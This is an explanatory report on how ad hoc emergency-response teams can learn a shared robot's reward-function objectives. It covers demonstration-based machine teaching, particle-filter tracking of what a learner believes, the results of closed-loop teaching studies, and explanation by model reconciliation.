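# Helping mixed human teams understand a shared robot's objectives in emergency response

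## The team, the robot and what its members need to know

People understand a robot's objectives when they know what it is trying to achieve and how it weighs competing aims, well enough to predict what it will do in a place where nobody has yet seen it work. Researchers in human-robot interaction mostly study how one person comes to understand one robot. Emergency response is harder because several people, who may have met that morning, work beside the same robot, have little time to learn how it behaves, and learn at different speeds.

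*Adaptive group machine teaching for human group inverse reinforcement learning*, by Jayaraman, Steinfeld and two other roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrates the problem for groups with an example. After an earthquake, an improvised team of trained professionals and amateur volunteers is building shelters. A robot brings the items they ask for, but it has trouble with rubble, has a limited range, and tends to recharge when it can. The team has to learn all this quickly because the work is urgent.

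Although that robot is hypothetical, improvised teams like this do exist. *Venezuelans scour collapsed buildings by hand while government machinery stands unused* (Saltman, Soares and Araujo, 2026) reports that nearly a week after two earthquakes struck Venezuela in June 2026, survivors were digging through rubble by hand while a government excavator stood idle for lack of petrol. Rescuers there did use snake-shaped robots to see into the debris, but people steered them remotely (Gouin-Peyrot, *Au Venezuela : des robots serpents fouillent les décombres pour retrouver des survivants*, 2026). Team members don't have to guess a robot's objectives while a person is steering it, but they may have to when it picks its own route.

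### A team of strangers

An ad hoc team is one whose members have not worked or trained together before the task. Psychologists study a similar kind of team, the fluid team. Driskell, Funke and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting fluid teams*, describe it as a group of experts, typically strangers, who assemble quickly for a short and urgent job, start at once and then disband. The shelter team differs in that its volunteers came because they were nearby and were not chosen for their expertise. Twigg and Mosel (2017), in *Emergent groups and spontaneous volunteers in urban disaster response*, found that such self-organised helpers are common in urban disasters and that formal plans rarely include them.

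An ad hoc team cannot train together with the robot in advance because the team does not exist until the work begins. The organisations that send teams out also have little reason to delay them for training. *A grounded theory for the performance of temporary disaster response teams* (2020), which draws on 13 years of United Nations disaster assessment missions, concludes that speed of deployment matters more than thorough preparation. It also lists varied membership among the factors that make these teams perform well, so a team would want to keep its mix of members even though the mix makes teaching harder.

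Joint training normally gives a team a shared mental model, a common understanding of the work that lets members predict what the others will do. According to *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, this model covers the equipment, the task and its procedures, the members' strengths and weaknesses, and how they depend on one another. A robot that chooses its own route fits nearly all of these categories, since it is equipment that people also have to coordinate with. Strangers start without a shared mental model. They also lack a team identity and trust, as Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues note in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022).

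Some evidence suggests that the common picture matters. *Examining non-technical skills for ad hoc resuscitation teams*, a review of research on medical teams, cites one study in which signs of a shared mental model accounted for as much as 23% of the variation in team performance. This is an association, and it concerns people treating patients rather than working with robots. There is less evidence on how mixed teams of people and machines form, which matters for ad hoc teams because they spend much of their short time together forming. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 studies and found that researchers had concentrated on how established teams divide up and coordinate their work and had largely neglected how teams form.

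In artificial intelligence research, "ad hoc teamwork" usually refers to a machine adapting to its teammates, whereas in the shelter example the people have to learn about the machine. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) defines the term as the challenge of building a single agent that can work with unknown teammates.

The members of a mixed team differ in several ways that are easy to confuse. Some know more about robots than others. A firefighter may have worked near tracked robots for years, while a schoolteacher who volunteers may have used only a robot vacuum cleaner. Members also have different roles, which require different facts about the machines. *A Linear Matching Bandit Approach to Online Multi-Human Multi-Robot Teaming* (2026) describes a disaster response in which people with medical, engineering and logistics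 skills work with drones and ground robots. The person managing supplies needs to know how long a delivery will take, while someone clearing debris needs to know where the robot will drive. Even two people with the same background and job can learn different amounts from watching the robot make the same trip.

The Carnegie Mellon research deals only with this ability to learn from examples. Jayaraman and colleagues use volunteers and professionals as an example of people who learn differently, but their model gives everyone the same prior knowledge. *Understanding Robot Minds* (Jayaraman, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) keeps that assumption and sorts its simulated learners into "novice" and "proficient". These labels describe only how much a learner extracts from a demonstration, so a surgeon with twenty years of field experience could be a novice.

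### What the robot is working towards

A robot's policy is the rule that determines its action in each situation. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that reverses when it meets stairs. In the robots this report covers, the policy follows from a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the designers want the robot to seek or avoid. The vacuum cleaner might gain points for collecting dirt and lose a great many for falling downstairs, so it takes a cautious route to dirt near a staircase.

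Roboticists do this arithmetic inside a Markov decision process, which is a formal description of a task. It consists of:

- the states, or situations the robot can be in (on which square of the site it stands, whether it is carrying the item);
- the actions open to it, such as moving one square or picking something up;
- a transition function, which gives the state that each action leads to, or the odds if the outcome is uncertain;
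- the reward function;
- a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count against immediate ones;
- the state, or range of possible states, in which the task starts.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends on the present state and the action, not on how the robot got there. The best policy is the one that yields the most reward over the whole task.

For a delivery robot, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a reward function with three features. Their difficult ground is mud, and the later papers on teams replace it with rubble. With rubble in place of mud, the robot's score for a trip is:

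**score = 3.5 × recharges − 3 × patches of rubble − 1 × steps**

The general form is R = w · φ, where φ lists the features and w lists their weights. Here the weights are −3 for rubble, 3.5 for a recharge and −1 for a step. When people say that this robot "prefers" to recharge, they mean only that the weighted sum is often higher when it does.

A few examples show how the weights affect the robot's behaviour, ignoring the discount factor and counting at most one recharge per trip. Suppose the direct way to the shelter crosses one patch of rubble. The robot loses 3 points by crossing and 1 point for each extra step it takes to go round, so it goes round if that adds two steps but crosses if it adds four. Recharging earns 3.5 points, so the robot will go to a charger that adds two steps to its trip but not to one that adds four. If a charger lies just beyond a patch of rubble, with no extra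 steps either way, the robot will cross the rubble to reach it, for a net gain of half a point. Someone who had concluded that the robot avoids rubble would not expect it to do this.

Lee and colleagues assume that the person watching already knows everything about the task except the weights. Experimenters can easily arrange this by telling participants which features count. The assumption is less likely to hold on a disaster site, where a volunteer may not know that there is a charger.

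### One path, many explanations

Suppose a volunteer sees the robot make the two-step detour round a patch of rubble. She can reasonably conclude that rubble is at least as bad as two steps, but she cannot tell how much worse. The table shows what the robot would do under four different rubble costs, with a step always costing 1.

| Cost of one patch of rubble | One patch, two extra steps to go round | One patch, four extra steps to go round | Three patches in a row, eight extra steps to go round |
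|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | crosses | crosses | crosses |
| 2.5 | goes round | crosses | crosses |
| 3 (the robot's actual weight) | goes round | crosses | goes round |
| 10 | goes round | goes round | goes round |

The path she saw rules out only the top row. A rubble weight of 2.5, 3, 10 or 100 would have produced the same trip. She also can't learn anything about recharging from it. Even a complete record of the robot's behaviour wouldn't reveal the absolute numbers, because multiplying all three weights by ten keeps their ratios, and therefore every path, the same. Researchers therefore ask how many steps a patch of rubble is worth, and choose further demonstrations to narrow the range.

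Not every wrong belief does harm. Someone who wrongly thinks the cost is 2.5 will still predict the robot correctly until it meets something like the three patches in the last column, but someone who thinks it is 10 will mispredict it at the first wide bank of rubble. Lee and colleagues base their argument on a case of the second kind. A person who has seen the robot avoid mud once may well expect it to take a four-step detour next time, but it drives straight through.

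Giving the team the three weights on a card would not be enough either. Lee and colleagues argue that people find it hard to work out a robot's best behaviour from numbers, especially when there are many features or when a feature is hard to define, such as aggressiveness in driving. Someone at a desk could manage three weights, but a volunteer holding up one end of a shelter wall is unlikely to compare routes in her head.

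### Where a wrong guess hurts

The same weights produce several ways for the shelter team to come to grief. These are worked examples and not recorded accidents.

A medic asks for blankets and expects the robot to come straight back, but it turns aside to a charger two steps off its route. On the grid the delay is two steps, but the model leaves out the minutes that a real battery takes to charge. Most of the time this only wastes time and effort, as the medic waits, or gives up and fetches the blankets herself while the robot completes a pointless trip. If she had asked for something to stop a bleed, the same mistake would be dangerous. The robot would make the same calculation in both cases because the reward function has no term for who is waiting or why.

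Another volunteer thinks the robot always takes the shortest route. To stay out of its way, he stacks panels on the clear ground beside a patch of rubble, but the robot's two-step detour runs right where he is standing. Many robots on assembly lines stop when a person enters their workspace, and Narayan notes that people who can anticipate the robot cause fewer of these stops. If the team's robot stops this way, the volunteer delays the team, but if it is loaded and cannot stop quickly, he could be hurt.

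In the worst case, a team member sees the robot go round some rubble, decides that it never crosses any, and later kneels on a wide bank of debris to free a beam. Going round this bank would take the robot four extra steps, so it crosses instead. She is low down and has little room to move, and the robot steers worst on debris. After seeing one demonstration, she is more confident but less safe than a colleague who saw none and kept an eye on the robot.

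None of the three weights refers to people. A robot that works among people needs sensors and a reliable way to stop, regardless of what its team has learned about rubble and batteries.

### Predicting, trusting and agreeing

Predicting the robot means being able to say what it will do in a new situation, which takes more than watching it. Paleja and colleagues use a standard scheme from research on situational awareness that separates perceiving what is going on, comprehending it, and projecting what will happen next. A volunteer who watches the robot's camera feed all morning can perceive a great deal and still be surprised when the robot heads for its charger.

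Trust is a willingness to rely on someone or something, and people often have to trust before they can predict what the other will do. Meyerson, Weick and colleagues (1996), in *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups*, used the term "swift trust" for the quick judgements that temporary groups make from whatever information they have. In a first-aid study, Brodin, Fernlund and Prytz (2025), in *The effect of leadership, emotional stability, and expertise marker on swift trust*, had 93 people at a Swedish university read about a man taking charge beside a burning car. Readers trusted him much more when he was calm and gave clear orders than when he was agitated and asked for their views. A vest marking him as a trained responder made no clear difference by itself, but it seemed to increase trust in the calm man and reduce trust in the agitated one. The readers were judging his manner, which gave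 them little basis for predicting what he would do in a different emergency.

A robot could plausibly win trust just as easily with a smooth gait and a fire service badge. Conversely, a person who can predict the shelter robot perfectly will rightly trust it less on a wide bank of rubble.

A team member can understand the robot and rely on it without agreeing with it. The medic may know that the robot will stop to recharge, and rely on it to return afterwards, but still think it should come to her now. Further lessons will not help her, because she already understands what the robot is doing and objects to it. She needs someone to change or override the robot's weights. Methods for teaching a robot's objectives do neither. They treat the robot's weights as correct and try to bring the person's understanding closer to them.

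Experiments can easily blur this difference. Lee and colleagues tested 216 people online, asking about "the best strategy" in a game where coloured shapes stood in for the mud and the charger. This design sensibly kept people's own ideas about mud out of the results, but it also gave participants no reason to disagree with the robot, while a medic in an earthquake may have several reasons to.

### The main answers

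Researchers have taken three approaches to the problem. Some teach the robot's objectives through demonstrations, then test whether people can predict its path. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) adapted the lessons to each learner's answers. This reduced regret, the reward lost when people's predicted paths fall short of the robot's best ones, by 43% compared with a baseline. Other researchers explain only what a person has misunderstood. A third group reduces what the team has to learn, either by building robots that are easy to read or that adapt to people, or by giving the robot a trained operator. The choice depends partly on whether one lesson can serve people who learn differently. Lopes and Melo (2019), in *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, showed that a single demonstration may not be enough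 for a class whose members differ too much, and Jayaraman and colleagues have tested their lessons for mixed teams only on simulated learners. The choice also depends on what can be concluded from a correct test answer, whether people who understand the robot work better and more safely beside it, and whether their understanding still holds when the robot, team or terrain changes.

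## Teaching the objectives with demonstrations and tests

The best argument for teaching people the robot's objectives before the work starts is that they can use what they learn in places nobody has shown them. A volunteer who knows that the robot treats crossing a patch of rubble as about as bad as taking three steps can work out its route down a new street, which she couldn't do by memorising its route down another. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, counted 25,600 possible demonstrations on one small grid in a toy version of the delivery task. Three weights generate all of these demonstrations, which are too many for anyone to learn one at a time.

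Once the work begins, the volunteer can use what she has learned without a screen or radio link, and engineers don't have to change how the robot behaves. But the teaching has to happen beforehand, when an improvised team has little time, so the teacher has to convey a lot with a few examples. The simplest case is teaching one learner.

### People as inverse reinforcement learners

In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers supply a reward function and a machine learns how to behave. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Computer scientists developed it for machines, but cognitive scientists have found that people reason about each other in a similar way. Lee and colleagues give the example of a manager who sees a new worker arrive on time every day, concludes that the worker values punctuality, and expects the worker to be on time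 for other things too.

The manager inferred what the worker values, then used that to predict what the worker will do somewhere else. Someone watching a robot has to do the same, first estimating the weights and then planning the best route under them. The method assumes that people can do both, at least roughly.

Machine teaching is the search for the examples that will best lead a learner to an answer the teacher already has. For robots, the teacher looks for the set of demonstrations D that will

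**maximise ρ(π̂(D, M), π), with n demonstrations in D**

π is the robot's policy, and n is the number of demonstrations there is time for. M is how the teacher assumes the student learns, in this case by inverse reinforcement learning. π̂(D, M) is the policy this student would expect after seeing the demonstrations D, and ρ measures how closely that policy matches π.

### What one demonstration rules out

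Researchers call the reward functions that fit a demonstration its behaviour equivalence class. This class contains every set of weights under which the path the robot took would have been the best path. A good lesson shrinks the class until the reward functions left in it all lead to nearly the same behaviour.

The shrinking works by comparison. A path reveals something about the weights only when one sets it beside another path that the robot could have taken and didn't. In this research the other path is a counterfactual, meaning what the learner would have expected the robot to do. Since the robot always takes its best path, that path must score at least as well as the expected one:

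**w · (μ(robot) − μ(expected)) ≥ 0**

- w is the list of weights, in the order rubble, recharge, step. The learner doesn't know them.
- μ(robot) is the list of feature counts along the robot's path: how many patches of rubble it crosses, how often it recharges and how many steps it takes. If later rewards count for less, each count shrinks by the discount factor for every step that has passed.
- μ(expected) is the same list for the path that the learner expected.
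- The dot means: multiply each difference in counts by its weight, then add the results.

Suppose the direct path to the shelter takes six steps and crosses one patch of rubble, while a detour takes eight steps and crosses none. The robot takes the detour. The counts are (0, 0, 8) for the detour and (1, 0, 6) for the direct path, so the difference is (−1, 0, 2). With each step weighted −1, the inequality becomes −w(rubble) − 2 ≥ 0. The weight on rubble is therefore −2 or lower, which means that crossing a patch of rubble is at least as bad for the robot as taking two extra steps.

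Now suppose that the way round another patch takes four extra steps, and the robot drives straight across. The difference in counts is (1, 0, −4), which gives w(rubble) + 4 ≥ 0. Rubble costs at most 4. Two short demonstrations have narrowed the cost from any number at all to somewhere between 2 and 4, with the true value of 3 in the middle. (Lee and colleagues illustrate the upper limit with two patches of mud and a four-step detour. If the direct path crosses both, a robot with these weights would lose 6 points by going through and only 4 by going round, so a single patch makes a clearer example.)

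More demonstrations can narrow the range. If the robot makes an eight-step detour round three patches in a row, the penalty for each patch is at least about 2.7 steps. If it crosses the same three patches instead of making a ten-step detour, the penalty for each is at most about 3.3 steps. A team that will never encounter a wide bank of rubble doesn't need that precision.

Each inequality is called a half-space because it keeps only what lies on one side of a flat boundary. Since only the ratios between the weights matter, researchers fix the length of w at 1, so every possible belief about the robot is a point on the surface of a sphere. A demonstration rules out part of that surface, and the remaining area measures how much the learner still has to find out.

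### Choosing what to show next

Huang, Held and colleagues took an early step towards using this with people in *Enabling Robots to Communicate Their Objectives* (2019). They gave each reward function on a fixed list a probability of being the one in the learner's mind, then chose demonstrations that would shift the probability towards the true one. As Lee and colleagues point out, this method works only if the true reward function is on the list, and the computation grows with the length of the list.

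Other researchers had found how to pick the smallest set of demonstrations that teaches a machine everything there is to learn. Lee and colleagues tested such sets on people in a 2021 paper. In the first of two online experiments, 54 participants saw two or three demonstrations in each of three puzzles and then predicted the best path in new ones. Those who saw the most informative demonstrations got 61% right, and those who saw the least informative got 67%. The gap was too small to count as a real difference, but a machine would have done better with more information. Participants also rated the demonstrations that contained the most information as the least informative. People apparently find it hard to take in several things from one demonstration.

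In a study of another 108 people, Lee and colleagues found that starting with easy demonstrations and building up, as teachers do, worked no better overall than going from hard to easy. Using uncluttered demonstrations that looked much alike helped more. People got 45% of the hardest tests right with these, compared with 31% when the demonstrations were cluttered and dissimilar.

One flaw in the researchers' 2021 method was that it rated a demonstration as equally informative on its first and second showings, although a person who has just seen it learns little from seeing it again. They had also generated the alternative paths by changing one of the robot's moves and letting it continue as well as it could. This produces paths nobody would expect, such as one that avoids the mud at first and then drives through it later.

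In 2022, Lee and colleagues replaced these with paths that a person might have in mind. They sampled beliefs that the learner could still hold, worked out the route each would lead her to expect, and compared that route with the robot's. The best next demonstration was the one that would shrink the remaining area on the sphere by the largest ratio. After the two-step detour, showing the robot refuse a four-step detour is useful because it will probably surprise her, while another two-step detour would teach her nothing.

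They also divided the reward function into small facts and taught them a few features at a time. Education researchers call such facts knowledge components. Here each one is a single limit on the weights, such as "rubble costs at least two steps". For the shelter robot, a course might run like this:

| What the robot does | Difference in counts (rubble, recharges, steps) | What a learner can conclude |
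|---|---|---|
| Goes two steps out of its way to avoid one patch of rubble | (−1, 0, 2) | Rubble costs at least 2 |
| Crosses one patch when going round would take four extra steps | (1, 0, −4) | Rubble costs at most 4 |
| Goes two steps out of its way to recharge | (0, 1, 2) | A recharge is worth at least 2 |
| Passes a charger that is four steps out of its way | (0, −1, −4) | A recharge is worth at most 4 |
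| Crosses one patch to reach a charger, with no extra steps | (1, 1, 0) | A recharge is worth at least what a patch costs |

The last row is the hardest because the learner has to weigh rubble against charging, so it comes after she has compared each of them with steps.

When Lee and colleagues tested these ideas, choosing demonstrations to surprise the learner raised scores on hard tests from 37% to 44% but lowered scores on easy tests from 90% to 83%. People also found these lessons more tiring. Introducing the features gradually made no measurable difference, perhaps because there were only three. The easy tests drew mainly on what people had seen first and the hard tests on what they had seen last. The course didn't check people's understanding along the way, so it may have moved on before they had absorbed the early lessons.

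### Keeping track of a learner who makes mistakes

Testing a learner between demonstrations can produce answers that conflict with what she was supposed to have learned. Suppose the volunteer has seen both rubble demonstrations, so in theory she puts the cost of rubble between 2 and 4. Her teacher then shows her a patch with a four-step way round, and she predicts that the robot will take it. That prediction makes sense only if she thinks rubble costs 4 or more. The only value that fits both the demonstrations and her answer is exactly 4, which is almost certainly not what she believes. Lee (2024), in *Making AI Policies Transparent to Humans through Demonstrations*, gives this kind of conflict as the reason for abandoning exact limits.

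The replacement is a particle filter, a technique that engineers also use to estimate where a robot is from unreliable sensor readings. Each particle is one guess at what the learner believes: a complete set of weights, placed as a point on the sphere. Each also carries a number for how plausible the guess is. (The papers call this number a weight as well, but it has nothing to do with the robot's weights.) After every demonstration or test answer, the software multiplies each particle's plausibility by a factor which, leaving out the constants that make the probabilities add up to one, is

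- **1** if the guess is on the side of the boundary that fits;
- **e^(κ n·x)** if it is on the other side.

Here x is the guess and n is an arrow of length 1, at right angles to the boundary, pointing into the side that fits the demonstration. On the wrong side n·x is negative, so plausibility falls exponentially with distance from the boundary. Guesses on the right side all keep full plausibility because the demonstration gives no reason to favour one over another.

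The number κ (kappa) sets how steeply a guess's plausibility falls, and Lee (2024), in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, set it to 2. At that value a single demonstration persuades only gently, which allows for a learner who looked away or misunderstood. If the learner already has the right idea about recharging and sees the first two-step detour, the guess that she thinks each patch of rubble loses the robot 3 points keeps all its plausibility. The guess that she thinks it loses 1 point keeps 79%, and the guess that she thinks it gains 3 points keeps 39%. κ represents, in effect, how much a person learns from each example, and at zero she would learn nothing. Lee gave everyone the same value, which is a reasonable start with one learner but a weakness once people learn at different rates.

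Over time, most of the plausibility collects on a few particles. The software then draws a new set around the likelier guesses, adding some random noise to keep them spread out. Occasionally, a test answer is so far from what the filter predicts that hardly any particle fits it, so the software adds new particles on the side that fits the answer. Lee borrowed this step from a method for helping robots work out where they are after someone has moved them without warning.

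### The teaching loop

With a running estimate of what the learner believes, Lee and colleagues could build tests into the course. For their 2024 study they grouped related knowledge components into lessons, and each lesson followed the same pattern:

1. The software shows the demonstrations for the lesson, such as the two that put a lower and an upper limit on the cost of rubble.
2. It sets a test. The learner traces the path she expects the robot to take in a new environment, which looks unlike the demonstrations and has distracting clutter.
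3. If she is right, the next lesson begins. If she is wrong, she sees the correct path and how hers differed from it.
4. She then gets a remedial demonstration, kept as plain as possible and aimed at her mistake.
5. A remedial test follows. If she fails it, she gets more tests with corrections, but no more demonstrations, until she answers correctly.

The volunteer who expected a four-step detour would first see the robot's real path straight across the rubble. Her remedial demonstration might show only one patch of rubble and a four-step way around it. The remedial test would put the same choice into a busier scene. The software updates the particle filter after each demonstration and answer, and uses it to choose examples that suit what the learner seems to believe. Her mistake may be about something other than what the lesson was teaching, so the software compares her path with the robot's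 to work out what to remedy.

Lee and colleagues took two ideas from education research. One is the zone of proximal development, the range of material that a student can manage only with help. The other is the testing effect, which is that people often learn more if they spend part of their study time answering questions instead of looking at more material. Because of the testing effect, someone who keeps failing gets more tests and no further demonstrations.

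### What the loop achieved

Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people online and analysed results from 204, with 68 in each of three groups. They excluded one person who made no mistakes during the lessons, and so never saw the remedial material, and another who needed unusually many attempts. One group saw only demonstrations, a second also took tests and saw the correct answers, and the third went through the full loop. All three groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests, 11 in the delivery task and 22 in a harder one, so the full loop's advantage did not come simply from showing people more material.

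In the harder task, the agent could fetch a skateboard that reduced the penalty for each later move, or follow a path that did the same. To predict the agent's route, people had to judge whether fetching the skateboard would lower the total penalty for the trip, despite the detour. Afterwards, everyone predicted the best route in six new environments for each task.

Average regret (the reward lost through wrong predictions) was 43% lower with the full loop (0.24) than with demonstrations only (0.42). The middle group averaged 0.29, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. The study therefore supports the full loop over demonstrations alone, but it does not show how much the remedial lessons add to ordinary tests and corrections.

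Most of the gain came from the skateboard task, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. In the delivery task, the one that resembles the shelter robot's job, it fell only from 0.21 to 0.16. Lee scaled the weights to an overall length of 1, so a single step in the delivery task is worth about 0.21. People who saw only demonstrations therefore lost about one step per test, and those who had the full loop lost about three-quarters of a step. For a robot this simple, a few well-chosen demonstrations teach people most of what they need to know about its objectives.

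People who received the full loop did not rate their understanding significantly higher than the other groups did. In the skateboard task, people who took tests without remedial lessons found the teaching less usable than those who took no tests, and several asked for more demonstrations. People probably find it frustrating to be told they are wrong and then moved on without a lesson.

Lee adds two results that make the success look more modest. Scoring each answer as right or wrong showed no significant difference between the groups, so the loop made people's errors less serious without clearly making them less frequent. When people guessed the weights afterwards, many did not get even the signs right, including 28 of the 68 people who had the full loop in the delivery task. Some people evidently predict fairly well without having worked out the reward function, so a correct answer may not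 show that they understand it.

Lee also tested the simplest alternative, which is to tell people the weights. One group got the numbers and a bar chart, in view throughout, with no demonstrations. Another got the numbers as well as the full loop. Average regret for all five kinds of teaching was:

| Teaching | Delivery task | Skateboard task |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Demonstrations, tests and corrections | 0.16 | 0.41 |
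| Full loop | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Weights only | 0.25 | 1.07 |
| Weights and full loop | 0.12 | 0.32 |

People given only the weights did badly on the skateboard task, although they had everything they needed to calculate the answer. They also rated their own understanding at 4.21 out of 5, while people given the full loop rated theirs at 3.65. They did much better on the delivery task, where they still scored below the full-loop group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Sanneman and Shah, whose work prompted the comparison, had found that stating the weights worked best in their two tasks, though they compared it with a different way of choosing demonstrations. A card listing the weights is therefore an easy addition to a lesson when the reward function is simple, but a poor substitute for the lesson when a good route depends on planning well ahead.

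### Letting people ask, and teaching a shared job

In all of these lessons the software decides what the learner sees, but the learner may know better where she is confused. Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, let people set up a situation on the screen and ask what the robot would do in it. One of their three simulated robots worked in a disaster area, where it put out the fire first, then cleared debris, picked up a patient and went to the hospital, always avoiding a pond.

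Each of their 24 participants learned about all three robots, with a different method for each. In the first method, a program chose the examples in the manner of Huang and colleagues. In the second, participants chose every example themselves, and in the third, they could mix the program's choices with their own. Participants had 25 examples per robot, each showing one action. For every robot, people who could mix scored higher than those who saw only the program's choices. The largest gap, 90% against 68%, was for a robot that sorted recycling.

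These figures are uncertain. The 24 people rotated through three methods, so only eight used each method on any one robot, and the differences in test scores were not statistically significant (p = 0.17 for predicting the robot's actions and 0.22 for ranking its objectives). Mixing also did about as well as having people choose every example themselves, so the program's suggestions may have added little. People's preferences were clearer, since three-quarters wanted both kinds of example and wanted to decide the balance themselves. On a team in a hurry, choosing her own examples would let a medic go straight to the case she cares about, such as whether the robot will recharge while carrying bandages, but she might not think to ask about the wide bank of rubble.

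Qian and Unhelkar also noticed that the robot people found hardest had the fewest possible situations, 400 compared with roughly 80,000 for the recycling robot. The harder robot sometimes drove backwards, which nobody expected. The length of a lesson may depend more on how much a robot differs from what people already assume than on how complicated it is.

The shelter robot's teammates also have to fit their own work around the robot's. In *Machine Teaching of Collaborative Policies for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues tried to teach a reward function that covers both partners' actions. A person and a simulated robot cleared toy ducks and bricks from a table, choosing items at the same time. Some items earned more if the robot took them, and others if the person did. If both reached for the same item, neither got it. Sometimes the best move was to take nothing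 and leave an item for the partner. The demonstrations therefore showed a robot and an ideal human partner working together.

Morris and colleagues compared easy, medium and hard demonstrations with a score sheet listing the rewards. People who saw the easy demonstrations did best at the task, and those given the score sheet were worst at identifying the strategy behind it. This was a pilot with 12 people, three per group, and the researchers report no significance tests. The pilot shows that one can build such lessons, and the score sheet's poor results fit what Lee found in the skateboard task. A much larger study is needed to find out whether easy examples are the best way to teach cooperation.

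### What the learner has to know already

The most serious objection to the method is that it assumes the learner knows everything but the weights. Suppose a volunteer has been taught about rubble but not about the charger, and the robot makes a two-step detour to recharge. She sees it leave a clear path and come back for no apparent reason. If she thinks only rubble and steps matter, the difference in counts is two extra steps and no less rubble. The inequality then requires the weight on a step to be zero or more, meaning that extra steps carry no penalty. If she accepts this, her earlier lesson that rubble is at least as bad as two steps no longer tells her anything. The particle filter would not detect that she doesn't know about the charger. Every particle includes a weight for recharging, so the software would treat her wrong answers as a mistake about how much a recharge is worth and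 show her another trip to the charger.

Wrong ideas about what the robot can do cause similar trouble. If a team member believes its tracks can't climb rubble, she learns nothing about its objectives from a detour, because she thinks it had to go around.

A short briefing deals with part of this by explaining, in one sentence anyone can follow, that the robot tries to recharge and to avoid rubble and extra steps. The demonstrations teach the difficult part, which is how the robot trades these goals off against each other. Read this way, the assumption requires somebody to brief the team first, which is realistic if the person who brings the robot knows what its designers put into the reward function.

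Lee's experience suggests that a briefing won't always be enough. In the 2021 experiments, the agent could abandon a job that wasn't worth the effort. The tutorials let people practice with the controls, but many still struggled with this option, and one participant complained of the effort of remembering "that you can quit at any time". Lee suspects that people faced with a task think about how to finish it and forget to ask whether they should. The later studies left the option out, which made the experiments cleaner, but a real robot may well give up on a delivery, and its teammates would need to anticipate that.

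The list of features may also be too long for a briefing. Lee's tasks had three, and people find it hard to reason about many more than that at once. For more complicated robots, Lee proposes grouping related features under a few broader headings and teaching those, though someone would first have to find headings that match how the robot behaves. The volunteer in the charger case doesn't need any of this, because she is missing only one fact. A colleague who noticed could point to the charger and tell her what it is.

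## Explaining only what a person has wrong

The volunteer who has never heard of the charger needs only one sentence of explanation, and a course of demonstrations would take longer. Chakraborti, Sreedharan, Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University introduced a method for cases like hers in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). Software compares a person's understanding of the robot and its task with the robot's own model, then corrects only the errors that make the robot's plan look wrong.

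People already have ideas about a robot before they work with it. In the example these researchers use most, the commander of a search team directs the operation from outside while a robot works in a damaged building, where fallen walls have closed some paths and opened others. She has a floor plan of the building, knows what the robot has gone in to do, and has a fair idea of what such a machine can do. Most of what she believes is right, and repeating it would waste her time. Reporting every change in the building would overwhelm her. She needs to hear about a fallen wall only if it makes the robot's route look like a mistake.

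Corrections also suit a team with no time to train, because they can wait until somebody is puzzled during the job, while lessons have to come before it. They let the robot keep its best plan when it might otherwise have to choose a worse one to match what people expect.

### The smallest correction that works

A plan is a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The robot's model is everything its software uses to choose one:

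- the starting situation, including the map;
- the goal;
- the actions open to it, with what must be true before each one and what each one changes;
- the cost of each action.

The human's model is what a person believes the robot's model to be. It can differ from her beliefs about herself. For example, she may know that she can climb a bank of rubble but doubt that the robot can.

A plan is optimal if no other plan reaches the goal at a lower cost. The robot's plan, π, is already optimal in the robot's own model. An explanation is a set of true corrections, E, that makes it optimal in the human's model too:

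**C(π, H + E) = C\*(H + E)**

H is the human's model, E is the set of corrections, and H + E is the corrected model. C(π, H + E) is the cost of the robot's plan in the corrected model, and C\* is the cost of the lowest-cost plan there. A minimal complete explanation is the smallest E for which C(π, H + E) = C\*. "Complete" means only that the person can no longer think of a better plan, though she may still be wrong about many other things.

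Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, describe a robot that has to get from point P1 to point P17 in a damaged building. The commander expects it to follow a corridor past P7 and P16, but the robot sets off towards P2. Her map has two errors that matter. It shows the blocked path from P16 to P17 as clear, and the clear path from P2 to P3 as blocked. To see why she needs to hear about both, suppose the corridor route takes 8 moves and the robot's takes 10.

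| What the commander has heard | What she expects | How the robot's route looks to her |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The corridor, 8 moves | Impossible |
| P2 to P3 is clear | The corridor, 8 moves | Possible, but two moves too long |
| P16 to P17 is blocked | Some other way round, if there is one | Impossible |
| Both corrections | The robot's route, 10 moves | The best there is |

If her map also shows a storeroom door as open when it is actually jammed, and neither route goes near it, the robot doesn't mention the door. To find the two corrections, the software starts from her map and tries single corrections, then pairs, then larger sets, until it finds a set that makes the robot's plan optimal. It has to recompute the best plan for each set it tries, so the search becomes slow when the two models differ in many places.

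Because costs are part of the model, the robot could also correct a belief about its objectives, for example by telling a volunteer that it treats a patch of rubble as equal to three steps. She would learn from one sentence what the demonstrations teach gradually. But the method assumes that she can then work out the best route herself, and in Lee's skateboard task, people who were given only the weights predicted badly.

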